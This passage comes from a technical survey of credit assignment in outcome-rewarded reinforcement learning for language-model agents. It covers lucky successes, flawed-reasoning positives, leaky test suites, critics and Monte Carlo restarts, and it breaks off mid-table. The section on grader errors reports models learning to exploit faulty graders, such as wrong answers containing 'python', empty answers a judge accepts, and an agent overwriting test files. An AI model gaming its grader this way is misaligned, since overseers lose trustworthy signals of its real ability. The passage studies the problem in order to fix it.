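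The proposed remedy, ESPER, replaces each run's return with an average over similar runs. One network sorts the runs into clusters, and a second is trained to predict from the cluster labels what the environment will do next. The first network is penalised when the labels improve that prediction, so the labels come to describe the agent's behaviour and not its luck. ESPER then assigns each run its cluster's average return and trains the policy on those averages. In the gambling example, a cluster of gambles would be assigned −3.5 and a cluster of safe choices 5. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a win gives a reward of 1, ESPER's best average return was 0.81, against 0.57 for the Decision Transformer. Increasing the data from 5% of the 5 million frames to all of them did not help the Decision Transformer. But ESPER depends on a reasonably good model of the environment,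 which may be hard to learn.

Another remedy, from *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), is to train the policy to rely only on what its own actions control. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) cuts the return short before stretches of driving that are strongly influenced by chance.

### Imitating 0/1 successes

Imitation is much safer when the reward is 0 or 1 and the agent copies all its successes. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, uses Bayes' rule to work out an action's share among the successful runs:

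new π(a|s) = old π(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

When the agent imitates its successes, the share of careful starts rises from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.60 / 0.50 = 0.60, and the share of sloppy starts falls to 0.40. After a sloppy start with the server up, the share of fix y falls from 0.60 to 0.33. The agent still imitates every lucky success of fix y, but these are too rare for y to keep its share. Russo proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. The method is closely related to outcome-only training, since one small imitation step on fresh successes points in the same direction as REINFORCE.

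But progress can be very slow. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round raises the overall success rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by the ratio of the two success rates. A policy that starts by choosing each action equally often would take 230 rounds to choose the better one 99% of the time, compared with 12 if the success rates were 40% and 60%. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that repeated rounds do approach the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took.

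Successful runs also make the environment look more favorable than it is. The package server is up in 80% of all the coding agent's runs but in 88% of its successful ones, so an agent trained only on successes encounters fewer outages in training than it will in use. Russo points out that the new policy can copy the actions in those runs but not the luck. This mismatch doesn't occur in plain text generation, where the environment adds no randomness.

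The gambling example went wrong because the rule for selecting runs did not match the goal. If the agent had started by choosing each action equally often and then imitated every run with a positive return, its new policy would have chosen the safe action 91% of the time. Weighting runs by their return also works, as in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021), which applies the same formula to returns other than 0 and 1. With 5 added to every payment to avoid negative weights, the new policy would choose the safe action 87% of the time. Russo finds that raising the threshold can speed up learning at first, because it separates good actions from mediocre ones more sharply, but very high thresholds favour actions with volatile results.

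### Choosing between noise and bias

With a correct reward and fresh runs, outcome-only credit is unbiased. It is also simple, and Rad and colleagues note that GRPO needs neither a critic nor a process reward model, which scores intermediate steps. The agent can still exploit the grader, but there is no second, learned scorer for it to exploit.

The main argument for finer credit is that noise becomes a bigger problem as runs get longer. When rewards arrive throughout a run, the return becomes less predictable with length, as Li, Nie and colleagues found when they compared driving returns over 100 and 1,000 steps. The variance of a 0/1 return is at most 0.25 for a run of any length, but a longer run divides it among more steps. If T steps matter equally and account for all of that variance, each step has an advantage of about ±0.5/√T. The agent must then take an action about 4T times before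 its average credit is two standard errors from zero, or 256 times if T is 64. The total update also gets noisier, because it adds up T gradients that are all multiplied by the same lucky or unlucky credit.

Accurate value estimates would remove the noise from later steps, but inaccurate ones add bias. The critic that overrated one state by 0.25 credited sloppy starts with +0.10 on average instead of −0.10. Its TD errors still have a lower mean squared error than outcome-only credit when averaged over fewer than five sloppy starts, but a higher one over more. If the critic overrates the state by only 0.05, the break-even point rises to about 140 starts. In long agent runs, the same state rarely comes up even five times, so a rough value estimate may still be better than none. But the critic's bias stays the same as similar runs accumulate, while the noise in outcome-only credit keeps averaging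 out.

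## What experiments show about lucky successes in training

In theory, successes that depend on one-off luck only add noise to training, while successes that a faulty grader allows every time add bias. The practical effect of either kind depends on how common it is and what a model learns from it. Researchers have counted lucky successes more often than they have tested their effect, and even frequent lucky successes may do little harm.

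### Successful runs with a weak process

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, looked for weak working methods behind successful software repairs. They collected 2,614 runs of the coding agent OpenHands on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs judged by tests. The runs used eight different language models. The team kept the 47 tasks with at least five successes, which left 1,815 runs, 1,136 of them successful. They classed 122 of the successes (10.7%) as "Lucky Passes".

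To judge a run, the team merged other successful runs of the same task into a branching reference of steps that had led to a working repair. It also labelled each step as exploring, editing, testing or bookkeeping. Each run then received up to 100 points:

- 25 for covering the steps of the closest path in the reference
- 25 for moving in an orderly way from exploring to editing to testing, with deductions for backtracking and blind retries
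- 18 for including every kind of step found in the reference
- 12 for taking those kinds of step in a similar order
- 10 for matching the reference's individual steps in roughly the right order
- 10 for passing the tests.

A successful run counts as Lucky if it scores below 47 points and Ideal if it scores 70 or more. Of the successes, 20.2% were Ideal and 69.1% fell in between. The cutoff of 47 came from a pilot study, where it best separated passing from failing runs on a related score with different weights.

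The score measures how orderly and conventional a run was, and it doesn't include an estimate of the chance of success. An agent that blindly tries up to ten repairs, each with a 30% chance of working, will succeed 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). It would score badly, but its success would owe little to luck. An orderly agent whose final edit had a 25% chance of working could score well, even though its success would include +0.75 of luck.

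The 122 Lucky Passes fall into five categories. The largest, with 42 runs, is the brute force described above. Another 41 are incomplete repairs that passed, according to Sahoo and colleagues, because the tests had gaps. In 19 short runs the agent never checked its work, and in five it explored for far too long. The remaining 15 are valid solutions that differ from the reference, and excluding them lowers the share of Lucky Passes to 9.4%.

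The incomplete repairs matter most for training because the same gaps in the tests recur from run to run. However, the team sorted the runs by rules about length, waste and coverage, and did not run stronger tests on the 41 repairs to see how many were wrong.

Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% of successes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 77.3% of its attempts, but 18.7% of those successes were Lucky, many of them short runs without a check. A capable model that skips checks it doesn't need would produce the same kind of run. The rates also depend on the choice of tasks, since ten tasks produced 63.1% of all Lucky Passes.

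Sahoo and colleagues point out that several public collections of agent runs keep every successful run as an example to imitate. They did not train a model on such runs, so their study does not show whether the weak ones do harm.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the nearest equivalent of a lucky success is a flawed positive, a solution that reaches the right answer through at least one invalid step. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps in solutions with correct answers from three other models, and flagged 20–40% of them. The range is approximate because, on a benchmark with known errors, about 15% of the solutions Qwen3-32B flagged were sound, and it missed about 9% of the flawed ones.

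The team then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome-only rewards. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of correct solutions with a flaw stayed at about 30%, so flawed successes became more common among all attempts. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, for instance, flawed successes would rise from 6% to 18% of attempts.

If each finished solution counts as a single action, equal rewards should keep the share of correct solutions with unsound reasoning constant. Under the imitation rule described earlier, every correct solution then becomes more common by the same factor, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

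The same way of reasoning may lead to the right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. Suppose a model reasons soundly half the time, and that sound reasoning reaches the right answer in 90% of attempts and flawed reasoning in 30%. The overall success rate is 60%, and a quarter of the successes are flawed. Relative to that rate, sound reasoning still gets an average credit of +0.30 and flawed reasoning −0.30, and one round of imitating successes raises the share of sound reasoning from 50% to 75%. Wen and colleagues argued in 2025 that outcome-only rewards favour sound reasoning, without anyone grading the steps, as long as it reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

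If so, one possible reason the flawed share did not fall is that the mix of solved problems changed. Ding and colleagues found flawed positives mostly on problems that a model rarely solved, and far fewer on problems it usually solved. As a model improves, it starts solving harder problems, so the flawed share could fall on each problem while the overall share stays level. Their curve pools the problems, so it cannot separate changes on each problem from changes in the mix.

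Ding and colleagues describe flawed positives as stepping stones. Early in training, when the model rarely produces a sound solution, rewarding flawed ones speeds up its progress. Later, the same rewards hold it back by reinforcing unreliable reasoning. In a first trial, they gave flawed positives the same reward as failures. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward, but ended up higher.

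Their full method, FAPO, gives a reward of 1 to a sound success, 0 to a flawed one and −1 to a failure. A smaller model, trained to find errors, judges whether a success is flawed. GRPO then compares each reward with the group's mean, so the credit for a flawed success goes from positive to negative as the model being trained improves. In a group with one sound success, two flawed ones and five failures, the mean is −0.5, so a flawed success is 0.5 above it. With five sound successes, two flawed ones and one failure, the mean is +0.5, so a flawed success is 0.5 below it.

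FAPO raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 51.0 to 54.8. The share of the model's correct AIME 2024 answers that the Qwen3-32B judge marked as flawed fell from 15.5% to 7.1%. The researchers themselves also checked 20 correct answers per model on each of three benchmarks. They found flaws in 15 of the 60 answers from ordinary training and in 9 of the 60 from FAPO, a difference that chance could easily produce.

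The better scores suggest that penalising flawed successes helps. But the penalty also lets FAPO learn from groups in which all eight attempts reach the right answer, as long as some solutions are sound and others flawed. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such groups. FAPO also has information about the reasoning that ordinary training lacks, because its error-finding model was trained on Qwen3-32B's labels. Either difference could account for part of the gain.

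The evidence that flawed successes are useful stepping stones early in training is weaker. With the 7-billion-parameter model, ordinary training scored 32.1, and three versions of the penalty scored 34.6, 36.8 and 39.6. The best version started penalizing flawed successes earliest, so rewarding them for longer did not help in this comparison. That claim rests mainly on the slow start of the first trial.

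### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

Testing whether false successes make a model worse requires changing only which successes earn a reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* does this with short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. Each exercise comes with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. An extended collection, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

The experiment used GRPO to train a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 exercises. The original tests decided the reward in one version, and the extra tests decided it in the other. Both versions used the same exercises and the same five random seeds, with eight attempts per group and 400 updates. The author preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 percentage points, before collecting the data. In the final evaluation, the extra tests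 scored both versions on 292 exercises that neither had trained on.

The model trained with the weak tests received 8.37 points more reward during training. On the new exercises it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower. The inflated reward had no detectable effect on its ability.

Much of the extra reward went to wrong programs. A program that passes the original tests but fails the extra ones may still be correct, because some of the extra tests are faulty or use inputs that the exercise rules out. The author therefore classified all 2,821 such programs under written rules and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false passes cluster in a few exercises. Two earlier versions of the rules had put the share at 68.84% and 59.91%.

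False passes could have become more common during training, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program was a false pass, so false passes received all the positive credit in the group. But their share of rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last.

The author repeated the experiment with small models from DeepSeek and Meta. The share of false passes fell slightly in DeepSeek's model and stayed level in Meta's. New runs of 800 updates with these two models also showed no growth, but the test with Meta's model would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

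Untrained copies of the models already made the same kinds of mistake. Among programs sampled from these copies that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones, nine of 11 recurring errors were at least as common as after training. Training with the weak tests seems to have let existing mistakes through without introducing new ones.

The wrong programs may have done so little harm because they had few similarities. The exercise with the most verified wrong programs produced 55, all different. Mishandling an unusual input in one exercise also does not help wrong programs pass the tests in the next.

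The only tentative signs of damage were on the 47 new exercises whose original tests were weak, where the first model did 1.60 points worse after training with weak tests. DeepSeek's model did 1.39 points better on such exercises, so there was no consistent pattern.

The 0.20-point gap is also less reassuring than it sounds, because neither version learned much. Training raised scores on new MBPP exercises by 2.3 to 2.9 points and on a second benchmark by 1.6 to 1.7. The true gap could be up to about 0.75 points, which would be around a third of the total gain. All three models were small, and each attempt was one short program, with no tools or changing environment. The experiment therefore tests recurring grader errors, not cases where a later step or a lucky event makes up for a poor step.

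### When grader errors do damage

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of unreliable graders and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

Models can tolerate many random errors in the verdicts used to train them. In 2026 experiments summarised by the review, Plesner and colleagues trained models on programming tasks and flipped some of the verdicts. When they flipped all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups, the best validation score stayed within two points of the score from training without errors. Flipping only 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score more, by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

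Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Accuracy on a standard test still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards, presumably because the correct rewards on the other 60% of questions outweighed the reversed ones. This tolerance depends on the model, as a different one collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30% of questions.

A grader's mistake does much more harm when the model can trigger it at will. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the grader accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". When it accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. Models did not learn to use a trick that worked only half the time.

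The damage depended on the trick's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, the same product that determines the average update to any action.

This helps explain why the weak MBPP tests did so little harm. A gap in one exercise's tests rewards a particular wrong program for that exercise, whereas adding "python" works on every question, so each success makes the trick more likely on all the others. An agent that learned to overwrite test files would be closer to the "python" case, because the same action would work on many tasks.

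Whether a model discovers such a trick can depend on luck. The review describes an experiment in which a language model judged mathematics answers. Five of ten training runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers that the judge accepted. A study with few runs can easily miss the problem. If each run had a one-in-five chance of collapsing, there would be a 33% chance that none of five runs collapsed.

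### Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions

A model that guesses on multiple-choice questions will often earn a reward with no sound reasoning at all. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, varied how easy this was. They trained two models with GRPO on versions of the same questions and tested them on questions with ten options. These are the accuracies in percent:

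| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten options | 58.61 | 50.07 |
| Two options, wrong one chosen at random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
| Two options, strongest wrong one | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Two options, weakest wrong one | 49.36 | 39.87 |

The researchers measured a wrong option's strength by how often the model being trained had picked it when it answered incorrectly.

A blind guess has a 50% chance of being right in each of the last three rows, so guessing alone cannot explain the differences between them. Replacing the strongest wrong option with the weakest lowered one model's score by 3.86 points and the other's by 7.11. Guo and colleagues argue that an obviously wrong option lets a model find the right answer by elimination despite flawed reasoning. Unlike guessing, elimination works again on the next attempt. But easy questions also produce more groups in which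 every attempt succeeds, so the lower scores may come from lost training signal as well as from rewarding flawed reasoning.

The effect of cutting the options from ten to two is even harder to interpret, because the cut raises the chance of a lucky guess from 10% to 50% and also makes the training questions less like the test. Guo and colleagues found that models did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options. When a model wrote eight more wrong options for each two-option question, accuracy recovered to 56.12% for Llama-3.1-8B and 50.71% for Qwen2-7B. The extra options made guesses less likely to succeed and also matched the test's format, so the recovery doesn't show how much harm the guesses had done.

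### Outcome-only training on long tasks

None of these tasks requires dozens of actions, and in longer runs a success can reward more poor steps. *Explore More, Drift Less* nevertheless argues that outcome-only rewards can be enough for long tasks. Its training method, CANOPY, gives every action in a run the same credit and uses no critic or step-level rewards.

The main test was AppWorld, a benchmark where an agent operates simulated everyday apps by writing and running Python code. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise, and each run during training could take up to 50 turns. On the standard test set, training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 32.4% to 83.2%, averaged over four attempts. The trained agent ranked first on the public leaderboard in February 2026 with a single-attempt score of 86.9%. A similar method raised a smaller model's success rate on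 SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%.

CANOPY deals with noise mainly by sampling more attempts at each task. Suppose an agent succeeds at a hard task 5% of the time. A group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure, compared with 81% for a group of 32. Larger groups also make the update less dependent on one lucky run. Among groups of eight with any success, 83% have exactly one, and that run receives all the positive credit. Among groups of 32 with any success, 40% have exactly one.

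Going back to groups of eight lowered the final score by 16.4 points, though it also meant training on a quarter as many runs. Updating the policy twice on each batch, so that the second update used runs from a slightly older policy, lowered it by 17.4 points. Both results fit the theory that outcome-only credit is unbiased for fresh runs and needs many of them. However, only one agent was trained for each comparison.

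All this sampling takes a lot of compute. The training set had only 90 tasks, but the agent attempted each one 32 times in each of 90 updates, for a total of about 259,000 runs. The paper includes no test of whether assigning credit to individual steps could have reached the same score with fewer runs.

It does test a *dense* reward, equal to the fraction of tests the final state passed. This scored 1.8 points lower than the all-or-nothing reward, a difference of about three of the 168 test tasks, which could easily be chance with only one training run of each kind. The dense reward distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure, but it cannot separate a good step from a lucky one because it, too, arrives at the end of the run and gives every action the same credit.

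The same is true of the four rewards that *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* compared on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent searches for flights, hotels and restaurants and then writes an itinerary that must satisfy many conditions. An itinerary earned the sparse reward only if it met every condition. The dense reward added points for each condition met, and the semi-sparse reward gave points for meeting all the conditions of one type. The staged reward began dense and ended sparse.

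The first three columns of figures show the percentage of successful itineraries for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The last column shows the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven unrelated sets of questions, which it answered with a search tool.

| Reward | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 41.9 |
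| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 38.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 42.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 36.7 |
| Staged | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 41.1 |

The sparse reward never came first, and the paper concludes from this that outcome-only feedback is not enough for long tasks. That seems too strong. The sparse reward trailed the best alternative by 1.1, 3.3 and 1.9 points. With 1,000 test tasks, the sampling error on such a difference is about two points, and variation between training runs would add to it. All four rewards improved on the starting model by far more than they differed from each other.

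With the largest model, the dense reward gave the best results on travel plans, but the model's accuracy on other questions fell by 5.2 points. This suggests that a more detailed reward can lead a model to learn habits specific to the training task, even when it improves the score on that task.

### The missing comparison

So far, the evidence of harm is clearest when one trick can fool the grader on many tasks. The MBPP experiment shows that false passes do not always do noticeable damage. The case against rewarding runs that look sound but succeeded by luck is inferred from benchmark scores, which also change when a method provides more learning signal or matches the test format. None of these experiments tests whether an agent takes fewer poor steps once luck is removed from its credit.

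The TravelPlanner researchers came close by using random tool failures with known probabilities, but they used the same kind of credit throughout. A fuller experiment would train two groups of agents on the same tasks, with the same random failures and a reliable grader. One group would learn from the outcome alone. For the other, the experimenter would subtract from the credit an estimate of how much each failure, or its absence, had changed the chance of success.

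The experiment would need chance events that matter more than the package server does in the coding example. Estimating the effect of each failure would require extra runs, so the outcome-only agents should get the same number of extra runs to train on. Otherwise, a better score might only reflect more sampling. The experimenter would need to compare how often the two groups succeed and how often they choose the poorer action.

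A less demanding test could use existing runs. Researchers could train one copy of a model to imitate successful runs that followed a weak process, and another to imitate the same number of orderly successes on the same tasks. If both copies did equally well on new tasks, with equally orderly runs, researchers would have little reason to filter out the Lucky Passes.

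## Estimating the chance of success in mid-episode

The coding example came with exact values, but a developer training a real agent has to estimate them, usually with a critic or with Monte Carlo estimates. (Some methods avoid both by averaging over runs that happen to reach the same state.)

### Training a critic

A typical training round goes as follows:

1. The current policy completes a batch of runs, and the grader scores them.
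2. The developer cuts each run off after every turn or token, which turns one run into many partial runs.
3. Each partial run gets the final return of its run as its label.
4. Training adjusts the critic to reduce the average of (V̂(sₜ) − Gₜ)², the squared gap between its prediction and the label.
5. The critic's predictions supply the credit for a policy update, and the cycle starts again with the new policy.

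The labels are as crude as outcome-only credit, since a partial run that ends in a blunder still gets a 1 if the agent later recovered, but averaging makes them useful. If 100 runs start sloppily and find the server up, about 45 get a 1 and the rest get a 0. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 0.45, which is the value of that state.

A language-model agent almost never reaches the same state many times, so its critic has to average outcomes over states it treats as similar. If it groups states badly, its estimate for a given state will be consistently too high or consistently too low. The critic is usually a second copy of the language model, with an output layer that gives a single number. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this copy and its optimizer take up 112 GB of memory (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari et al., 2025, *VinePPO*).

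### Restarting from a saved state

VinePPO, the method these researchers propose, replaces the critic with Monte Carlo estimates. The credit for one step takes four operations:

1. Save the state before the step and the state after it.
2. Let the current policy finish K fresh runs from each.
3. Take the share of successes from each state as its value.
4. Subtract the first value from the second.

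The result is a TD error with Monte Carlo values in place of a critic's. VinePPO uses the fresh runs only for this measurement and does not train the policy on them. (Developers also use restarts to label steps for process reward models.)

The estimate is right on average for any K, but its standard error is √(p(1−p)/K), where p is the true chance of success. A step's credit is the difference between two estimates, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large:

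| Restarts per state (K) | One value, p = 0.9 | One value, p = 0.5 | Difference of two, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

These errors are large compared with the effect of most steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a set of math solutions changed the chance of success little or not at all. Even the choice between careful and sloppy work in the coding example changes the value by only 0.10 either way. With nine restarts, the standard error of that change is 0.24. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200 restarts from each state.

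Training can use far fewer restarts, because the errors average out over many updates. But too few can make a step's credit noisier than it would be with no intermediate estimates. When the chance of success is close to 0.5, credit based only on the outcome has a variance of 0.25, while the difference between two Monte Carlo estimates with K restarts per state has a variance of 0.5/K. One restart per state therefore doubles the variance, two leave it unchanged, and nine reduce it to 0.056.

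### What restarts cost and require

Restarting nine times from every turn of a 64-turn run would require 576 extra runs. Each would cover about half the task on average, so the agent would have to generate almost 300 times as much text as in the original run.

In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters took 3–6 seconds per game step, which made restarts with the model too slow. They finished the runs with random moves instead, completing more than 1,000 runs in under three seconds in the puzzle game 2048. The average result of these runs is the state's value for a random player. That may be a fair guide in 2048, where a crowded board is bad for any player. But a coding agent that issued random commands would almost never fix a bug, so nearly every state would get a value of zero.

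Restarts also require an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is easy in plain text generation, because the model can read the partial solution again and continue. A coding agent needs a snapshot of its files, databases and running programs. Live websites and other external systems may not allow snapshots. An agent cannot unsend an email, and a web page may have changed by the second attempt. *FOCUS* (Jiang, Jurayj et al., 2026) assumes that the developer can copy at least some intermediate states and sample from them repeatedly. Its agents search a fixed collection of documents, not the live web.

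A full snapshot also preserves facts the agent has not seen, such as an unopened file that determines whether fix y will work. Every restart after fix y then ends the same way, so the estimate from restarts is 0 or 1. A critic that sees only the agent's history would learn to predict 0.25 if a quarter of such cases succeed. Both estimates are right on average over many such cases, so a disagreement on one run does not prove the critic is wrong.

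### Restarts against a critic in mathematics

VinePPO first appeared in October 2024. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on competition problems from MATH and school problems from GSM8K. Each method got 64 attempts at every training question. VinePPO used nine restarts per state and treated roughly a line or a sentence as one step.

VinePPO had the highest test accuracy with both models on both collections. Each update took longer than PPO's, 380 seconds against 80 for the smaller model and 583 against 312 for the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth as many updates with the smaller model and about a third as many with the larger one. Reaching that accuracy took a third of PPO's total time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger one.

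The researchers then looked for faults in PPO's critic. They measured the value of each step in DeepSeekMath's solutions with 256 fresh runs, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03. From one state they sampled five next steps and checked whether the critic's highest prediction was for the step with the highest measured value. For most of training, the critic's accuracy stayed close to the 20% expected from random guessing. VinePPO's estimates, each based on nine runs, usually identified the right step, which suggests that the five steps did not all have the same value.

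The critic had looked healthy by the standard measure. Its *explained variance* was between 0.7 and 0.9. This is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for:

1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

Here v is a true value, v̂ the prediction and v̄ the average true value.

The critic also came closer to VinePPO on a test of accuracy that did not involve ranking. By the end of training, 65% of its predictions were within 0.05 of the measured value, compared with 70–90% of VinePPO's throughout training. An estimate from nine restarts can only be a multiple of 1/9, and no multiple of 1/9 is within 0.05 of 0.5, so VinePPO's high score must come mainly from states where success or failure was almost certain.

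Better values may not be the only reason for the speed-up. PPO worked best with λ = 1, so its credit included all the luck of later steps, while VinePPO's credit left that luck out. The comparison therefore shows that step-by-step credit can work well with unbiased values, but it doesn't show how much the critic's errors hurt PPO.

### Why a critic can predict well and rank badly

A critic can achieve high explained variance by recognising which tasks are hard. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. In every task, a good action raises the chance of success by 0.10 and a bad one lowers it by 0.10. The difference between tasks then contributes 0.16 to the variance of the values, and the choice of action contributes 0.01. A critic that always predicts 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.1 on hard ones has an explained variance of 0.16/0.17, or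 94%, but it cannot rank the good and bad actions because it gives them the same value.

Training rewards the critic little for telling actions apart. The 0/1 results have a variance of 0.25, of which the task accounts for 0.16, the action for 0.01 and chance after the action for the remaining 0.08. Recognising hard tasks therefore removes 64% of the squared error that a constant prediction would make, and telling the actions apart removes only another 4%.

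A critic can also rank actions perfectly while predicting the chance of success badly. If it overrates every state of a task by 0.20, the error cancels in any comparison between two actions.

*From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in critics for agents. The study used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The researchers sampled several actions from the same point in a run, continued the run several times from each, and checked whether PPO's critic ranked pairs of actions correctly. The critic's accuracy fell with distance from the end of the task, and in the farthest third of states it approached the 50% expected from guessing.

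Kazemnejad and colleagues found the opposite pattern in mathematics, where the critic's errors grew larger as a solution progressed. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on what it has memorized, while later steps are more varied. Another possible reason for the difference is that a shopping agent's last page may show whether it chose the right product, whereas the last lines of a solution don't show whether the answer is correct. The results also use different measures, and ranking actions becomes harder when their values are similar, even if the critic's errors stay the same size.

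Another way to test this is to look at the direction of change within a single solution. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) restarted an 8-billion-parameter model 128 times from each of nine points in its mathematics solutions, then checked whether PPO's critic correctly predicted a rise or a fall between neighbouring points. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint they tested and 45.91% at the last. In one case, the model falsely claimed that an equation had only one solution, which cut its chance of success by 0.992, but the critic predicted a rise of 0.036.

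Some of the measured changes are only noise, so even a perfect critic would score below 100% on this test. But when Wang and colleagues kept only changes larger than one standard error, ordinary critics did little better, scoring about 51% with the policy held fixed.

### Two ways to improve the critic

Liu and colleagues' method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, which predicts the chance of success separately from the return. The chance of success and the return differ when an environment gives partial rewards or the developer discounts later rewards. SCALE computes credit from changes in the predicted chance using a GAE-style sum, then adds it to the ordinary credit.

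The added credit has a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how reliable the predictions have been. The weight is the product of two scores. The first is the share of the variance in results that the predictions explain. The second is how much the predictions improve on always predicting the average success rate, as measured by the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted chance and the 0/1 result.

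With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SCALE succeeded in 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, averaged over three runs. The best competing methods reached 94.5% and 79.7%, and PPO reached 80.4% and 68.7%. The tasks were fairly short. The trained agent took about 19 steps in ALFWorld and seven in WebShop.

On AppWorld with Qwen3-8B, PPO scored 26.68 and SCALE scored 49.12, but much of this gain may not come from the new credit. SCALE still scored 43.97 when Liu and colleagues kept the second output but left its credit out of the policy update, and 39.91 when they removed the second output.

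The reliability weight also does not measure whether a critic can rank actions, because both of its scores measure prediction across all states. The critic that recognised only whether a task was hard or easy cannot rank any pair of actions, but its Brier score is 0.09, against 0.25 for a constant prediction. Both of the weight's scores are 0.64, and the weight is 0.41.

TPPO instead changes how the critic builds up its predictions. By Bayes' rule, an action multiplies the odds of success by

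(its frequency in successful runs) / (its frequency in failed runs)

where both frequencies are for runs from the same state. In the coding example, the odds at the start are 1 to 1. Careful starts make up 60% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones, so a careful start raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, which is a chance of 0.60. On a logarithmic scale, the multiplications become additions. TPPO's critic therefore outputs one number per token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. It learns from the final result alone and needs no restarts.

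With the policy held fixed and the same training loss, this raised the critic's accuracy at telling rises from falls from 50.70% to 52.71%. For changes larger than one standard error, accuracy rose from 51.14% to 53.94%. The critic was still not much better than chance at telling which parts of a solution helped.

Yet Wang and colleagues report that training with this critic raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 34.6 with PPO to 41.6 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5 to 45.9 for an 8-billion-parameter one. GRPO scored 35.4 and 38.5. These experiments used λ = 1, so the critic served only as a baseline for the final result. It was clearly better than PPO's critic in that role. After the first checkpoint, its credit had the same sign as credit based on Monte Carlo values 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's did. The results are good evidence that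 a better baseline helps, but they do not show that the critic can pick out good steps.

### Spending restarts where the critic is wrong

FOCUS combines a critic with a limited number of restarts. Jiang and colleagues applied it to agents that write a summary when their history gets too long and then continue from the summary. These points serve as the saved states. In the simplest case, where every restart runs straight to the end, the value of a state is

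(critic's prediction + number of successes) / (1 + number of restarts)

The critic's prediction counts as much as one run. Suppose the critic predicts 0.70 for a state whose true value is 0.45. Two successes in four restarts would bring the estimate to (0.70 + 2)/5 = 0.54. Training the critic on the restart results then improves its later predictions.

FOCUS chooses which state to restart from by estimating how much another restart would reduce the expected squared error of that state's value estimate. Suppose the critic predicts 0.70 for a state and the agent has continued from it once. By the paper's formula, the priority of another restart is 0.050 if that run failed and 0.016 if it succeeded, so it is about three times as high after the more surprising result.

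This rule could introduce a bias of its own. Suppose the critic's estimate of 0.70 is correct, and the budget allows a second run only if the first one fails. After a success the estimate stays at 0.85, while after a failure a second run may correct it. The average estimate is then 0.735 instead of 0.70, because lucky successes never get a second run. For a state that the critic rates below 0.5, surprising successes would get the second run instead, and the estimate would tend to be too low.

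Jiang and colleagues compared the methods with the same generation budget per update. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Benchmark | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
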